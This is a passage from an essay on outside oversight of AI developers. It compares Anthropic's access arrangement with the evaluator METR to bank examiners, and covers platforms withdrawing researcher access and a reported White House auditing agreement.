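Bank examiners can look at internal records and talk to staff, which outside testers of AI products usually can't. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

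The veto is important because consultants at New York banks softened their findings when clients objected. Anthropic has a right only to narrow redactions, so it should find it harder to get a finding softened. Comparing METR to a bank examiner still overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a public authority that can order changes, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it, and its access depends on an arrangement Anthropic chose to make.

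Companies that voluntarily give outsiders access can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) draws on Belli's experience as a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising, and in 2024, Meta closed a tool that outsiders used to monitor its platforms. Belli contrasts this with European food law, which defines what counts as safe and has public authorities take their own samples.

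Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement covers more companies than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

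Both arrangements were designed for companies that develop AI models or supply the computing behind them, not for specialist filter vendors. An examiner might learn how well a model provider's own safeguards work, which would help deployers that rely on them, but a deployer that buys a separate filter would learn nothing about it.
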